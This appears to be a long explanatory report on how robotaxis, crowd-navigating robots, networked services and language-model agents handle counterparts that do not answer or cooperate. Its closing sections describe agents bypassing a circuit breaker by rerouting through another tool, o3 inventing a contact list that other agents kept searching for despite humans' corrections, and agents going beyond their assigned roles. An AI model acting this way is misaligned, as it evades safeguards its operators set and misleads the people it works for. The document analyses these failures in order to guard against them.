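The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it.

The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out of the area, but the section sets no deadline for the cars to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars inside the area must exit and that no more may enter. However, California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department changed its definition of an "avoidance area" to match the statute, under which the company's duty is to issue the direction. That limit on the duty is understandable, since a company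 can't guarantee that a car will get out of a traffic jam. An official who sends an order therefore can't assume that the street will be clear two minutes later.

During the fire on 20 December, the city sent its first message to avoid the area at 17:32, when it dispatched the crews, and the first crew arrived at 17:36. Under the new law, Waymo would have had to direct its fleet away from the area by 17:34. That might have kept more cars from approaching, but it would not have freed a car that was already stopped and waiting for an assistant. A sudden order to leave could also cause more requests for help.

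The hotline rule addresses the dispatchers' main complaint, since the 53-minute wait was more than 100 times the new limit. The rule makes no exception for disasters, so companies need enough staff to meet the limit even then. However, the law sets no time limit for moving the car after the call is answered. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the city hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move the car, according to KQED, in which case a firefighter still has to drive it away.

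To enforce the rules, the state will not renew a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies. Under regulations that the California DMV announced in April 2026, police can also issue notices when a driverless car commits a moving violation, and the DMV can restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company operates.

### Robotaxis that should have held back

In the power cut, cars stayed where they were when they should have moved. Several incidents in autumn 2026 involved the opposite mistake. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, police slowed the traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris from the road. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes how a Waymo car tried to get past the patrol cars until officers blocked it with their vehicles.

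The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic, which it would normally be right to overtake. A human driver understands that police holding back a whole freeway are ordering drivers not to pass. Geofencing would be of limited use here because the roadblock moves and may last only a few minutes.

On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The state found an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the recent construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

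Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, one concerns closed freeway lanes, which were involved in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has no final solution yet, so for now it is keeping the cars off freeways, a crude remedy that works without the software having to recognise a closed lane.

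The other recall, which Waymo has addressed with a software update, concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. A car could obey an officer's signal to stop and then have trouble when a large vehicle hid the officer from view. The car can no longer detect the officer, who is in effect an unresponsive counterpart. It is safest for the car to assume that an order to stop remains in force until somebody cancels it. The car also needs a way to find out whether the officer has left for good, or it will wait indefinitely. Calling a remote assistant is a reasonable choice if one is available.

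At a dark traffic light, a car has no signal to obey and should follow the rule for a four-way stop. An officer's order, however, still applies after a lorry blocks the car's view of the officer. A general setting that makes cars bolder or more cautious can't get both cases right.

After the power cut, Waymo said it wanted its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions earlier reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively. The available evidence doesn't link either change to the incidents in November, so it doesn't show that the company overcorrected.

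Accounts of these incidents can also differ. On 20 November, a Waymo car entered the scene of a serious crash in Phoenix that police had taped off. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the junction. According to Waymo, the tape had come loose from a patrol car and fallen. It said the robotaxi inched forward, then stopped when an officer stepped in front of it and signalled. In both accounts, an officer at the scene had to contact Waymo before the car left.

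## Robots and cars among pedestrians who do not make way

The robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut stopped to wait for an answer. A robot in a crowd can also stop when it has no fault and needs no answer, because its planner finds no path that meets its safety limit. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. It occurs once the surroundings become complex enough, and the robot then stands still or makes needless manoeuvres. Yet Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a usable path typically exists.

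### Why better prediction does not help

A planner of this kind first predicts where each person will walk, then searches for a path that avoids them all. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy. Suppose that in five seconds a person could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the predicted spot (an invented figure). That circle covers about 7 square metres, so three people could rule out 21 square metres of floor.

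Trautman and Krause conclude that freezing has little to do with individual prediction or its uncertainty, though more accurate predictions would shrink the circles. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) does count growing uncertainty among the causes, but agrees that a robot can still freeze when it knows everybody's exact trajectory.

For example, suppose three people walk abreast down a corridor, with gaps of 40 cm between them, towards a robot that is 60 cm wide. The robot's planner predicts perfectly where each person would walk if the robot weren't there, and none of the gaps is wide enough. But two of them would each step 15 cm aside as they got closer, leaving a gap of 70 cm. Predicting each person's path separately misses this, however accurate the predictions, because it leaves out how people respond to the robot.

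### Predicting everyone together

Trautman and Krause instead predict the paths of the robot and the people jointly. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes a version of this method.

1. For each person and for the robot, the planner forms a probability distribution over whole paths, based on their movements so far and their likely destinations.
2. It samples combinations that contain one path for everybody.
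3. It multiplies the probability of each combination by a factor for every pair and every moment, 1 − α × e<sup>−d/(2h²)</sup>, where d is the distance between the two. The parameter h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts.
4. It picks the most probable combination, and the robot takes the first step of its own path. Then the planner starts again with new observations.

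With α = 0.99 and 2h² = 0.5 metres (invented settings), the factor is 0.19 for two paths that pass 10 cm apart and 0.87 for two that pass a metre apart. A combination of paths in which everybody goes straight on and collides therefore becomes improbable, and one in which the robot keeps going while two people move over slightly can be the most probable.

This works only if people adjust. Trautman and colleagues write that their method assumes the prediction correctly describes behaviour, which they say is presumably untrue. In their experiments, a mistake mattered little because the robot was slow. At 0.3 metres a second, a robot that needs half a second to stop travels at most 15 cm. A car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in the same half second, before it has begun to brake, so it cannot safely head for a gap that doesn't exist yet.

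### The cafeteria experiments

The researchers tested the planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, among 5 to 30 people who had been given no instructions. Signs at the doors warned them about the robot and the filming. The robot had to travel 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked people, but the planner received only the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision, roughly what the robot's own sensors could have supplied. Over about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and completed 488.

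An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. These runs counted as unsafe, so an unsafe run was typically a stand-off rather than a crash.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction for each person | 126 | 63% |
| Joint prediction, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint prediction, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

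Trautman and colleagues conclude that the planner with separate predictions was unsafe more than three times as often as the best joint planner, but the two planners faced different crowds. Crowds had about 0.55 or more people per square metre in 46% of the runs with separate predictions and only 19% of the joint planner's runs. The paper's counts imply that, with the same mix of crowds as the other planner, the joint planner would have been unsafe in about 32% of its runs, which is still half the rate with separate predictions. This estimate rests on few runs in dense crowds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, both planners consistently failed, and humans found it extremely hard to steer the robot remotely.

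The planner with separate predictions found no safe way through the middle, but it rarely stood still. It sent the robot creeping along the walls, which the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid. A simpler planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed down for people, was always safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped completely and waited for the crowd to thin out.

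The robot's appearance mattered too. At first it was a low platform with a camera and a laptop, and people in denser crowds hardly noticed it. The team then gave it a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. People can't make room for a robot they haven't noticed, so a joint planner on an inconspicuous robot would rely on cooperation it doesn't get.

When the robot's way was blocked, the joint planner also kept it turning on the spot to find an opening. This made the robot look busy, whereas people could not tell whether a stationary robot was waiting for them or switched off. One customer worked out what the robot was doing and kept stepping in front of it for fun.

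### What has changed since

Joint prediction requires a lot of computation. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) estimates that covering the possible actions of n people over T time steps takes on the order of 2<sup>2nT</sup> samples. For five people and ten steps, that is 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Its proposed method needs on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> samples, which is 32 for five people.

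More recent planners often learn from simulated crowds or steer the robot towards less crowded areas before it gets stuck. One such planner from 2025 reached its goal faster in simulation without becoming less safe, and also ran on a real robot in indoor corridors. Steering away from crowds helps if there is a quieter route. Planners that assume everyone will help avoid collisions still often freeze in dense simulated crowds, and real pedestrians don't always help. The delivery robots in Seoul still relied on honking and waiting.

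### The car that always stops

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, use the term "freezing robot" for a different problem. The car has a path, but pedestrians keep stepping into it because they know the car will stop. Modeling cooperation more accurately does not help the car if pedestrians have no reason to cooperate.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars. It models a crossing as a game of *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The car and the pedestrian each choose to go or to wait. Waiting carries a penalty of D, a collision carries a much larger penalty of C, and going while the other waits carries no penalty.

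| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car waits** | Both lose D | Car loses D |
| **Car goes** | Pedestrian loses D | Both lose C |

Suppose the car goes with probability p. The pedestrian then expects to lose pC by going and D by waiting, and these are equal when p = D/C. The same calculation applies to the car. If both go with probability D/C, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, which makes this a *mixed equilibrium*. If waiting takes 10 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, each goes 1% of the time, and they collide in one encounter in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and 1,000 seconds is far too low for a collision.

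If pedestrians know the car will always stop, p is zero. A pedestrian then risks nothing by going, so the pedestrian always goes and the car always loses D.

Refusing to stop now and then leaves the car no better off than always waiting, and it leaves the pedestrian worse off. In the mixed equilibrium, the car loses D on average whether it waits or goes, which is exactly what it loses by always waiting. The car does better only in another equilibrium, in which pedestrians wait and cars go.

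In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) writes that on most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car that reliably stops removes these reasons to yield. Pedestrians could then cross safely wherever the car can see them in time to brake, and would even gain by behaving unpredictably.

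### How much do pedestrians take advantage?

The main field evidence comes from driverless shuttles that ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, between 2014 and 2016. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), citing a study of this trial that was still in preparation, reports that people regularly pushed in front of the shuttles, some for fun, once they had learned that the shuttles always stopped.

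*Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019), the published analysis, gives a milder picture. In 22 hours of video, pedestrians and cyclists appeared to keep as far from the shuttles as they could. Risky behaviour was more likely on narrow stretches, where cyclists in particular rode close alongside. The La Rochelle videos date from the fifth month of the service, so residents had had time to learn how the shuttles behaved. The shuttles were also slow, and in Trikala they mostly had their own lane, so other road users had less to negotiate with them.

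Even if every pedestrian took advantage, the car's delay would depend heavily on how many there were. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and never wait, and the car needs a 5-second gap to pass. If an average of r pedestrians arrive per second, the car's average wait is (e<sup>5r</sup> − 1)/r − 5 seconds.

| One pedestrian on average every | Car's average wait |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
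| 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1 second | 2 minutes 22 seconds |

A car that always yields therefore loses little time on a quiet street but barely moves in the crowd outside a busy station. Any measure that makes pedestrians wait needs to be justified by conditions in crowded places, and should probably apply only there.

### Sequential chicken

A real encounter lasts several seconds, during which each side can watch the other. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara et al., 2018) models this as a game called "sequential chicken". The car and the pedestrian approach the same square of a grid at right angles. Each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to advance one square or two. Each side loses time by arriving later, but they collide if they reach the square together. They can't swerve, and they can communicate only through their positions.

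Each turn is a game of chicken, and its outcome sets the starting positions for the next turn. The solution works backwards from the final positions, as in ACAS X, except that two agents choose at each step. If both are equally far from the crossing point, each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer. An agent yields more often if a collision would be worse for it than for the other. Camara and Fox note that buying a heavier car can therefore be rational, as long as not everybody else does the same.

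The best strategies always leave a small probability of a collision, which Camara and Fox call a "credible threat". Most encounters still end safely, but the risk makes some pedestrians yield.

The threat works only on people who can respond to it. Suppose a car drives on when a pedestrian waits, and fails to stop one time in a million when a pedestrian is in the way. Suppose also that in a million encounters a year, the pedestrian in the way has not noticed the car or cannot move. On these invented figures, the car will hit one such pedestrian a year on average, while the people the threat was meant to deter wait safely on the kerb. Camara and Fox regard deliberate collisions as unethical and warn that the law might treat a programmed death as premeditated.

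The model also needs a value for D/C, which experiments have not established. Camara, Romano and colleagues had eight pairs of people play the model as a board game, and the players valued saving time above avoiding a crash, especially when the winner received extra chocolate. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, a virtual-reality study by Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, found that people valued avoiding a collision about 8 times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, this means being hit by a car is as bad as a delay of 0.16 seconds. In a later virtual-reality experiment that Camara and Fox describe, people valued avoiding a collision as much as saving an almost unlimited amount of time. These results vary too widely to determine how boldly a real car should drive.

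### Can a small penalty replace the threat?

Camara and Fox propose replacing the rare collision with a milder, more frequent penalty. The car would always stop, but it would make stepping out in front of it unpleasant. They mention horns, water jets and showing offenders on a video billboard, and they chose to study a car that drives uncomfortably close to pedestrians.

In the game of chicken, such penalties must reach a minimum size to deter pedestrians. If stepping out leads to a penalty with probability q, and the penalty is as bad as losing s seconds, the pedestrian will wait only if qs is greater than D. Since q can't exceed 1, the penalty must be worse than the wait. If D is 10 seconds, a honk that bothers people as much as losing 5 seconds will not deter them even if the car honks every time. D is also much higher for someone running for a train than for someone out for a stroll.

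Pedestrians must also expect the penalty before they step out. A honk at a person who is already in the road comes too late to affect that decision, though it may affect the next one if the person often meets the same cars. (This makes it a repeated game, where retaliation raises problems of its own.)

Sounding a horn is a stronger signal if it alerts an inattentive pedestrian to a car, but an escalation if it is meant to humiliate someone who has already seen the car. The sound is the same in both cases, and the car can't easily detect whether the pedestrian has seen it.

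The evidence for pressure is poor. In the questionnaire studies described earlier, it worked less well than friendly or neutral requests.

Movement seems to be a better signal than displays. Madigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) with a supposedly self-driving vehicle that displayed information to pedestrians on its front. Most people still relied on the vehicle's distance and speed. Drivers interviewed by Šucha (2014) said they made pedestrians yield by refusing to slow down or by speeding up. Camara and Fox report that people in virtual reality preferred a car that made decisions quickly. A car can decide quickly without threatening anyone, for example by braking early and clearly when it is going to stop.

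A car that creeps towards a person already in the road communicates through its movement, but it also reduces the time that person has to get away. The car must therefore stop without fail, and its planner must not treat the space the person is expected to leave as already free.

Waymo's reported move to more assertive driving is not a real test of this either, because the incidents described earlier mostly involved closed roads and police. A useful test would compare conflicts with pedestrians and delays per mile on the same streets before and after the change.

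### People who cannot hear or move

Camara and Fox give a formula that shows who bears the cost of a car that comes close. A pedestrian can get out of the way unaided only if the car is further away than

v × t + w × v / u

where v is the car's speed, t is the pedestrian's reaction time, w is the car's width and u is the pedestrian's walking speed. At shorter distances, the pedestrian has to trust the car to stop. (At very short distances, even the car can't prevent a collision.) The table assumes a car 2 metres wide that creeps forward at 3 metres a second, or 11 km/h. The pedestrians' figures are invented.

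| Pedestrian | Reaction time | Walking speed | Must trust the car within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert adult | 1 second | 1.1 m/s | 8.5 m |
| Slow walker | 1 second | 0.5 m/s | 15 m |
| Slow walker who does not hear the car | 3 seconds | 0.5 m/s | 21 m |
| Person who cannot move | – | 0 | Any distance |

A manoeuvre that mildly annoys one pedestrian could terrify another without achieving anything. A horn has no effect on a deaf pedestrian, and a blind pedestrian who hears one may not know which way to step.

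These people can't avoid the penalty by behaving differently, so they may receive it repeatedly. Camara and Fox suggest that future models could estimate individual preferences from a pedestrian's age or other features, but warn that this could conflict with equality and data protection law. Such estimates would not solve the problem, because many disabilities are invisible and a car that misses one will penalise someone it should have spared. Camara and Fox also find almost no precedent for engineers deliberately building systems that harm members of the public, even slightly, for the benefit of others.

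### Taking turns

A traffic light settles the game of chicken without threats from the car. If it lets each side go half the time and both obey, nobody collides and each side loses D/2 on average, half as much as in the mixed equilibrium. Someone who sees a red light has a good reason to wait, because the other side is about to go.

A car that always stops weakens that reason, because a pedestrian who ignores the red light is still safe. Cities would have to rely on habit or the police to keep people from crossing on red, and neither requires the car to judge who deserves a penalty. Millard-Ball writes that planners could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or give the busiest streets to pedestrians and let cars drop people off at the edge of the district. The better option depends on what the street is for, and a car's software has no authority to decide that by honking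 to clear pedestrians out of the way.

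## Software agents calling a service that does not answer

A car can detect a pedestrian who stays in its way. A program that sends a request over a network has only the reply to go by. If no reply arrives within a set time, called the *timeout*, the program has to choose its next step without knowing which of these things happened:

- the network lost the request;
- the service has crashed;
- the service is slow and may still reply;
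- the service did what the request asked, but the network lost the reply.

If the request was to charge a customer's card, resending it is right in the first case but charges the customer twice in the last.

### Slow or dead?

No timeout is long enough to tell a slow service from a failed one with certainty, because the internet does not guarantee that messages and replies will arrive within a known time. If it did, a missed deadline would mean that the service had failed.

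This limits what programs can agree on. In the *consensus problem*, several programs each start with a 0 or a 1, and all those that keep working must settle on the same value. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that in a network without time bounds, every protocol for this problem might run forever, even if only one program can crash. The proof starts from a state in which both outcomes are possible and shows that any waiting message can arrive at a moment that keeps both possible. An unlucky sequence of delays can therefore postpone the decision indefinitely.

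The result applies only to protocols that follow fixed rules and must finish in every possible case, and it doesn't mean that they usually fail to finish. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) explains that researchers already knew how to solve the problem in networks with time bounds.

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) shows that programs need little extra information about crashes to reach agreement. A *failure detector*, which lists the programs it suspects of having crashed, is enough even if it is sometimes wrong, provided that most programs keep working and the detector meets two conditions. It must eventually suspect every crashed program for good, and it must eventually stop suspecting at least one working program. Until then, its mistakes can delay a decision but can't cause conflicting ones. No detector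 can guarantee both conditions without some limit on delays, but real networks are usually stable enough for timeouts to work.

A timeout is therefore evidence that a service is down, and the strength of that evidence depends on how busy the service is. In an example with invented figures, a service is down 0.1% of the time, and when it is up, 0.01% of its replies take longer than 5 seconds. After 5 seconds without a reply, there is a 91% chance that the service is down. If the service is overloaded and 30% of its replies take that long, the chance is only 0.3%. A program with a fixed timeout will make most of its wrong diagnoses during an overload, when a wrong diagnosis does the most harm.

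### How three tries become 27 calls

Large services consist of layers that call each other. For example, an article in ACM Queue describes a file system that depends on a coordination service, which depends on the system that looks up network addresses. Each layer has its own timeouts and retries.

Suppose a user's request passes through three layers of programs, each of which tries up to three times before it reports a failure. If the service below them is down, the bottom layer calls it three times. Each try by the middle layer therefore causes three calls, and each try by the top layer causes nine. One user request can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls.

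The table shows the average number of calls per user request if each call fails independently with the same probability.

| Calls that fail | All three layers retry | Only one layer retries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 27 | 3 |

Retries add almost no load when failures are rare, so ordinary tests may not reveal this problem. When nearly every call fails, the service receives many times its normal load. If overload caused the failures, retries also make the next call more likely to fail. Retrying in only one layer avoids most of the extra load, but the teams responsible for the different layers have to agree on which one.

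### Failures that outlast their cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a *metastable failure*.

In an invented example, a service can handle 1,000 calls a second, and users send 700. A brief fault makes every call time out, so callers try three times each and the load rises to 2,100. When the fault ends, capacity returns to 1,000 calls a second, but the service is still receiving 2,100. The queue grows until each call waits longer than its timeout. If the service handles calls in order of arrival, it then spends all its time on calls that have already timed out. No caller gets an answer in time, so every caller makes all three tries and the load stays at 2,100.

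The service can recover only if users send fewer than 333 requests a second, since 3 × 333 is about 1,000. It had been handling more than twice that rate comfortably. Restarting the service helps only if somebody also clears the queue or turns users away.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues looked for such failures in public incident reports from organisations of all sizes. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 is a well-documented recent case. It lasted about 15 hours and affected thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. This timeline comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

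| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48, 19 October | The network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need, disappear |
| 02:25, 20 October | Engineers have restored the addresses |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work for EC2, which rents out virtual machines, and restart some of its management servers |
| 05:28 | EC2 can launch new machines again, but many requests hit the limit |
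| 06:21 | A backlog delays the network connections of new machines |
| 10:36 | Network connections are back to normal |
| 13:50 | EC2 works normally |

EC2's management software has to renew a time-limited lease on each physical server before it can place new machines there. The leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. At 02:25, the software started to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies before they cleared the queues by restarting servers.

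The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and EC2 needed another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover. Only the first three hours of that recovery clearly fit the description of a metastable failure. After that, EC2 was working through a backlog while engineers deliberately held back requests.

The outage also began with a slow program. AWS runs three copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's addresses. One copy checked that its plan was the newest but was then unusually slow to apply it. Meanwhile, another copy installed a newer plan, which the slow copy then overwrote. The other copy then deleted the outdated plan and all the addresses with it. The initial check would have been enough if there had been a limit on how long a copy could take.

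Later that morning, the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, kept removing working servers and putting them back because health checks failed on servers whose network settings had not fully arrived. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 09:36, and the connection errors stopped. AWS is now limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, a sensible precaution for any failure detector that can be wrong.

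Engineers still have no systematic way to protect a system against metastable failures that nobody has seen before, as Bronson and colleagues acknowledged. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model to predict whether a system can get stuck in such a failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations for the same purpose.

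### Backoff, from 1986 to now

Brooker (2021) welcomes the work on metastable failures but thinks it overstates its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers have long known about such problems. The internet's history supports him. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes how, in October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers were resending packets that were still waiting in queues, so the network filled up with copies.

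Jacobson's changes made each computer adjust its timeout to how much recent reply times varied, so that a merely slow reply was less likely to trigger a copy. Computers also sent less after a loss and then increased the rate gradually. If a packet still got no reply, they used *exponential backoff*, which means doubling the wait after each failed attempt. (Ethernet had already used a randomised form of backoff in the 1970s.)

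A common version for today's services is

wait = a random time between 0 and min(cap, base × 2<sup>n</sup>)

where n is the number of earlier retries. With a base of 1 second and a cap of 20 seconds, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then always 20 seconds. The average wait is half of that. Randomness matters because a fault often hits many callers at once. If 1,000 programs all waited exactly 16 seconds, they would all return together. With random waits of up to 16 seconds, about 63 return each second.

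Backoff gives a service time to recover from a short fault, but it may not end a long overload. In the invented example, 700 new users still arrive every second and each still causes three calls, so backoff only delays the return to 2,100 calls a second. Backoff worked better in 1986 because a waiting connection also held back the rest of its data, whereas new users of a website do not wait for earlier ones to finish.

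### Budgets, breakers and requests that are safe to repeat

A *retry budget* limits a program's total number of retries, for example to one for every ten first attempts. With this budget, the load in the invented example could reach only 770 calls a second, which the service can handle, so the overload would end when the fault did. If all three layers had such budgets, one user request would cause at most 1.1³ = 1.33 calls on average instead of 27. But some users would get an error that one more try would have prevented.

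A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a service that keeps failing. It has three states:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, calls fail immediately without reaching the service.
- Half-open: after a pause, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows when the breaker is closed.

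A single breaker can be too crude when a service fails only partly. Suppose a service keeps its customers' data on ten machines and one of them fails. A breaker that opens at 50% errors will stay closed, and one that opens at 5% will also cut off the nine tenths of customers whose data is still available. Separate breakers for each machine solve this, if the caller knows which machine it needs.

An overloaded web service can also reply with an error and a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or a date after which to retry. This is more useful than silence because the caller doesn't have to guess how long to wait. Callers should still add a random delay, since many of them may have received the same time and would otherwise all retry at once.

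None of these measures makes it safe to repeat a payment. A request is *idempotent* if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. "Set the delivery address to 5 Mill Lane" is idempotent, but "charge 40 euros" is not. To make a payment safe to retry, the caller usually attaches a unique identifier to it and uses the same one for every retry. The service stores the identifier with the result. If it receives the identifier again, it returns the stored result and doesn't charge the card again. This also works when the payment succeeded and only the reply was lost.

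### Agents that improvise

An ordinary program does the same thing after every timeout, but an agent built on a language model chooses its next step each time. This can help if, say, an error message explains how to correct the request. But the agent may also bypass safeguards without anyone intending it. If a circuit breaker blocks one tool, the agent may reach the same overloaded service through another. If the agent resends a payment request with a new identifier, the service will treat it as a second payment. These safeguards therefore belong in the software that carries out the agent's calls, where the model can't change them.

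AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends automatic cutoffs, essentially circuit breakers, for everything an agent depends on. In its example, a cutoff stops calls to a service after 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, then allows a new attempt every 30 seconds. All agents should be able to read the state of a cutoff, because 1,000 agents that each tested a broken service every 30 seconds would send it 33 calls a second.

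AWS recommends that when a tool fails, the agent try an equivalent tool, then a reduced service, then a referral to a human. The agent should tell users when quality has dropped. Teams should test these fallbacks every quarter by causing failures on purpose, because measures that work separately can fail in combination. For example, if 700 requests a second switch to an alternative that can handle only 300, the alternative fails too.

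### What agents propose when problems pile up

In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) tested how language models respond to repeated failures in simulated healthcare work, looking at two qualities. *Operational resilience* is the ability to revise blocked work, preserve what progress is possible and make problems visible. *Considerate participation* means taking account of the people affected, the agent's own role and the surrounding work. An agent that finishes its task by leaving extra work for a nurse might be resilient but inconsiderate.

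The researchers wrote 12 tasks, such as registering patients and delivering supplies, and ran each five times with GPT-5.5 and five with Claude Opus 4.8. In each of the 120 runs, problems grew from light to medium to heavy. Every stage brought bad news about the technology, the person being served and the wider operation, and earlier problems stayed unsolved. The table shows the number of runs in which the proposed actions had each feature.

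| Proposed actions (out of 120 runs) | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry or use another way to advance the task | 104 | 59 | 31 |
| Ask people for help | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Leave the core of the task dependent on people | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| Give a specific role or team a concrete task | 5 | 59 | 62 |
| Go beyond the agent's assigned role | 6 | 23 | 49 |

In one run, an agent was registering a patient with a badly cut finger when the data connection timed out. It retried once and carried on with the registration. After a second timeout, with the bandage soaked and other terminals failing too, it alerted clinical staff and recorded the minimum details locally. When the system broke down completely, the agent stopped trying to register the patient, sent an emergency alert, kept the details it had and notified the technical staff.

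This is a reasonable sequence, but the study doesn't show that the agents would handle a live failure this well. They only wrote plans, and the next problem followed regardless of what they proposed. In the example, the first error message contained advice to retry. The scenarios also removed alternatives step by step, so the growing reliance on people partly reflects the design. The counts cover what the agents proposed, not whether it was appropriate. For example, telling the patient to keep pressure on the wound counts as going beyond a registration agent's role, although it is probably good advice.

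The agents' weak point was that their requests for help were often too vague. At the heavy stage, all 120 plans involved people, but only 62 told a specific role or team what to do. An alert to "staff" may reach five people who each assume another will respond.

### Partners that answer wrongly

Agents that work together can also fail when every message gets a prompt reply. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. In the report's example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and the class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city.

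Reid and colleagues' main remedy is a structured form with a field for each detail, so that the booking agent can notice an empty field and ask about it. They also recommend defining each agent's role, instructing agents to ask for clarification, and logging how each agent interpreted what it received. A form is not enough between organisations, because they may understand "deadline" or "authorised" differently. They also need to agree on definitions and test their agents together. On the open internet, an agent may be unable to tell a confused counterpart from a hostile one, so Reid and colleagues advise treating all unknown counterparts as untrusted.

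A fallback that triggers only when a service does not respond will miss wrong answers. The AWS support centre was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the October outage, the system responded with invalid data, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers.

Reid and colleagues also describe a public experiment in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. A breaker that counts failed calls might never have opened, because the file system was working. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on an agent's rate of actions, total use of resources and number of tool calls, and the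 last two limits could have ended the search.

### Retry, reroute, reduce or refer

The choice depends on whether the fault is likely to pass, whether a repeat could do harm and how much time is left.

| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| The fault looks brief, the request is safe to repeat and the retry budget allows it | Retry with random backoff |
| The service has said when to return, and the task can wait | Wait until then |
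| The breaker is open, and an independent alternative has spare capacity | Take another route |
| There is no alternative, but part of the task is still useful | Work in a reduced mode and tell the user |
| The agent can't establish whether a payment went through, or the next step exceeds its authority | Refer |

An alternative is independent only if it doesn't rely on the component that failed. Two booking tools that use the same database will both fail if that database fails. An explicit refusal, whether from an access control or a person, is an answer rather than a fault, so the agent should not look for a way around it.

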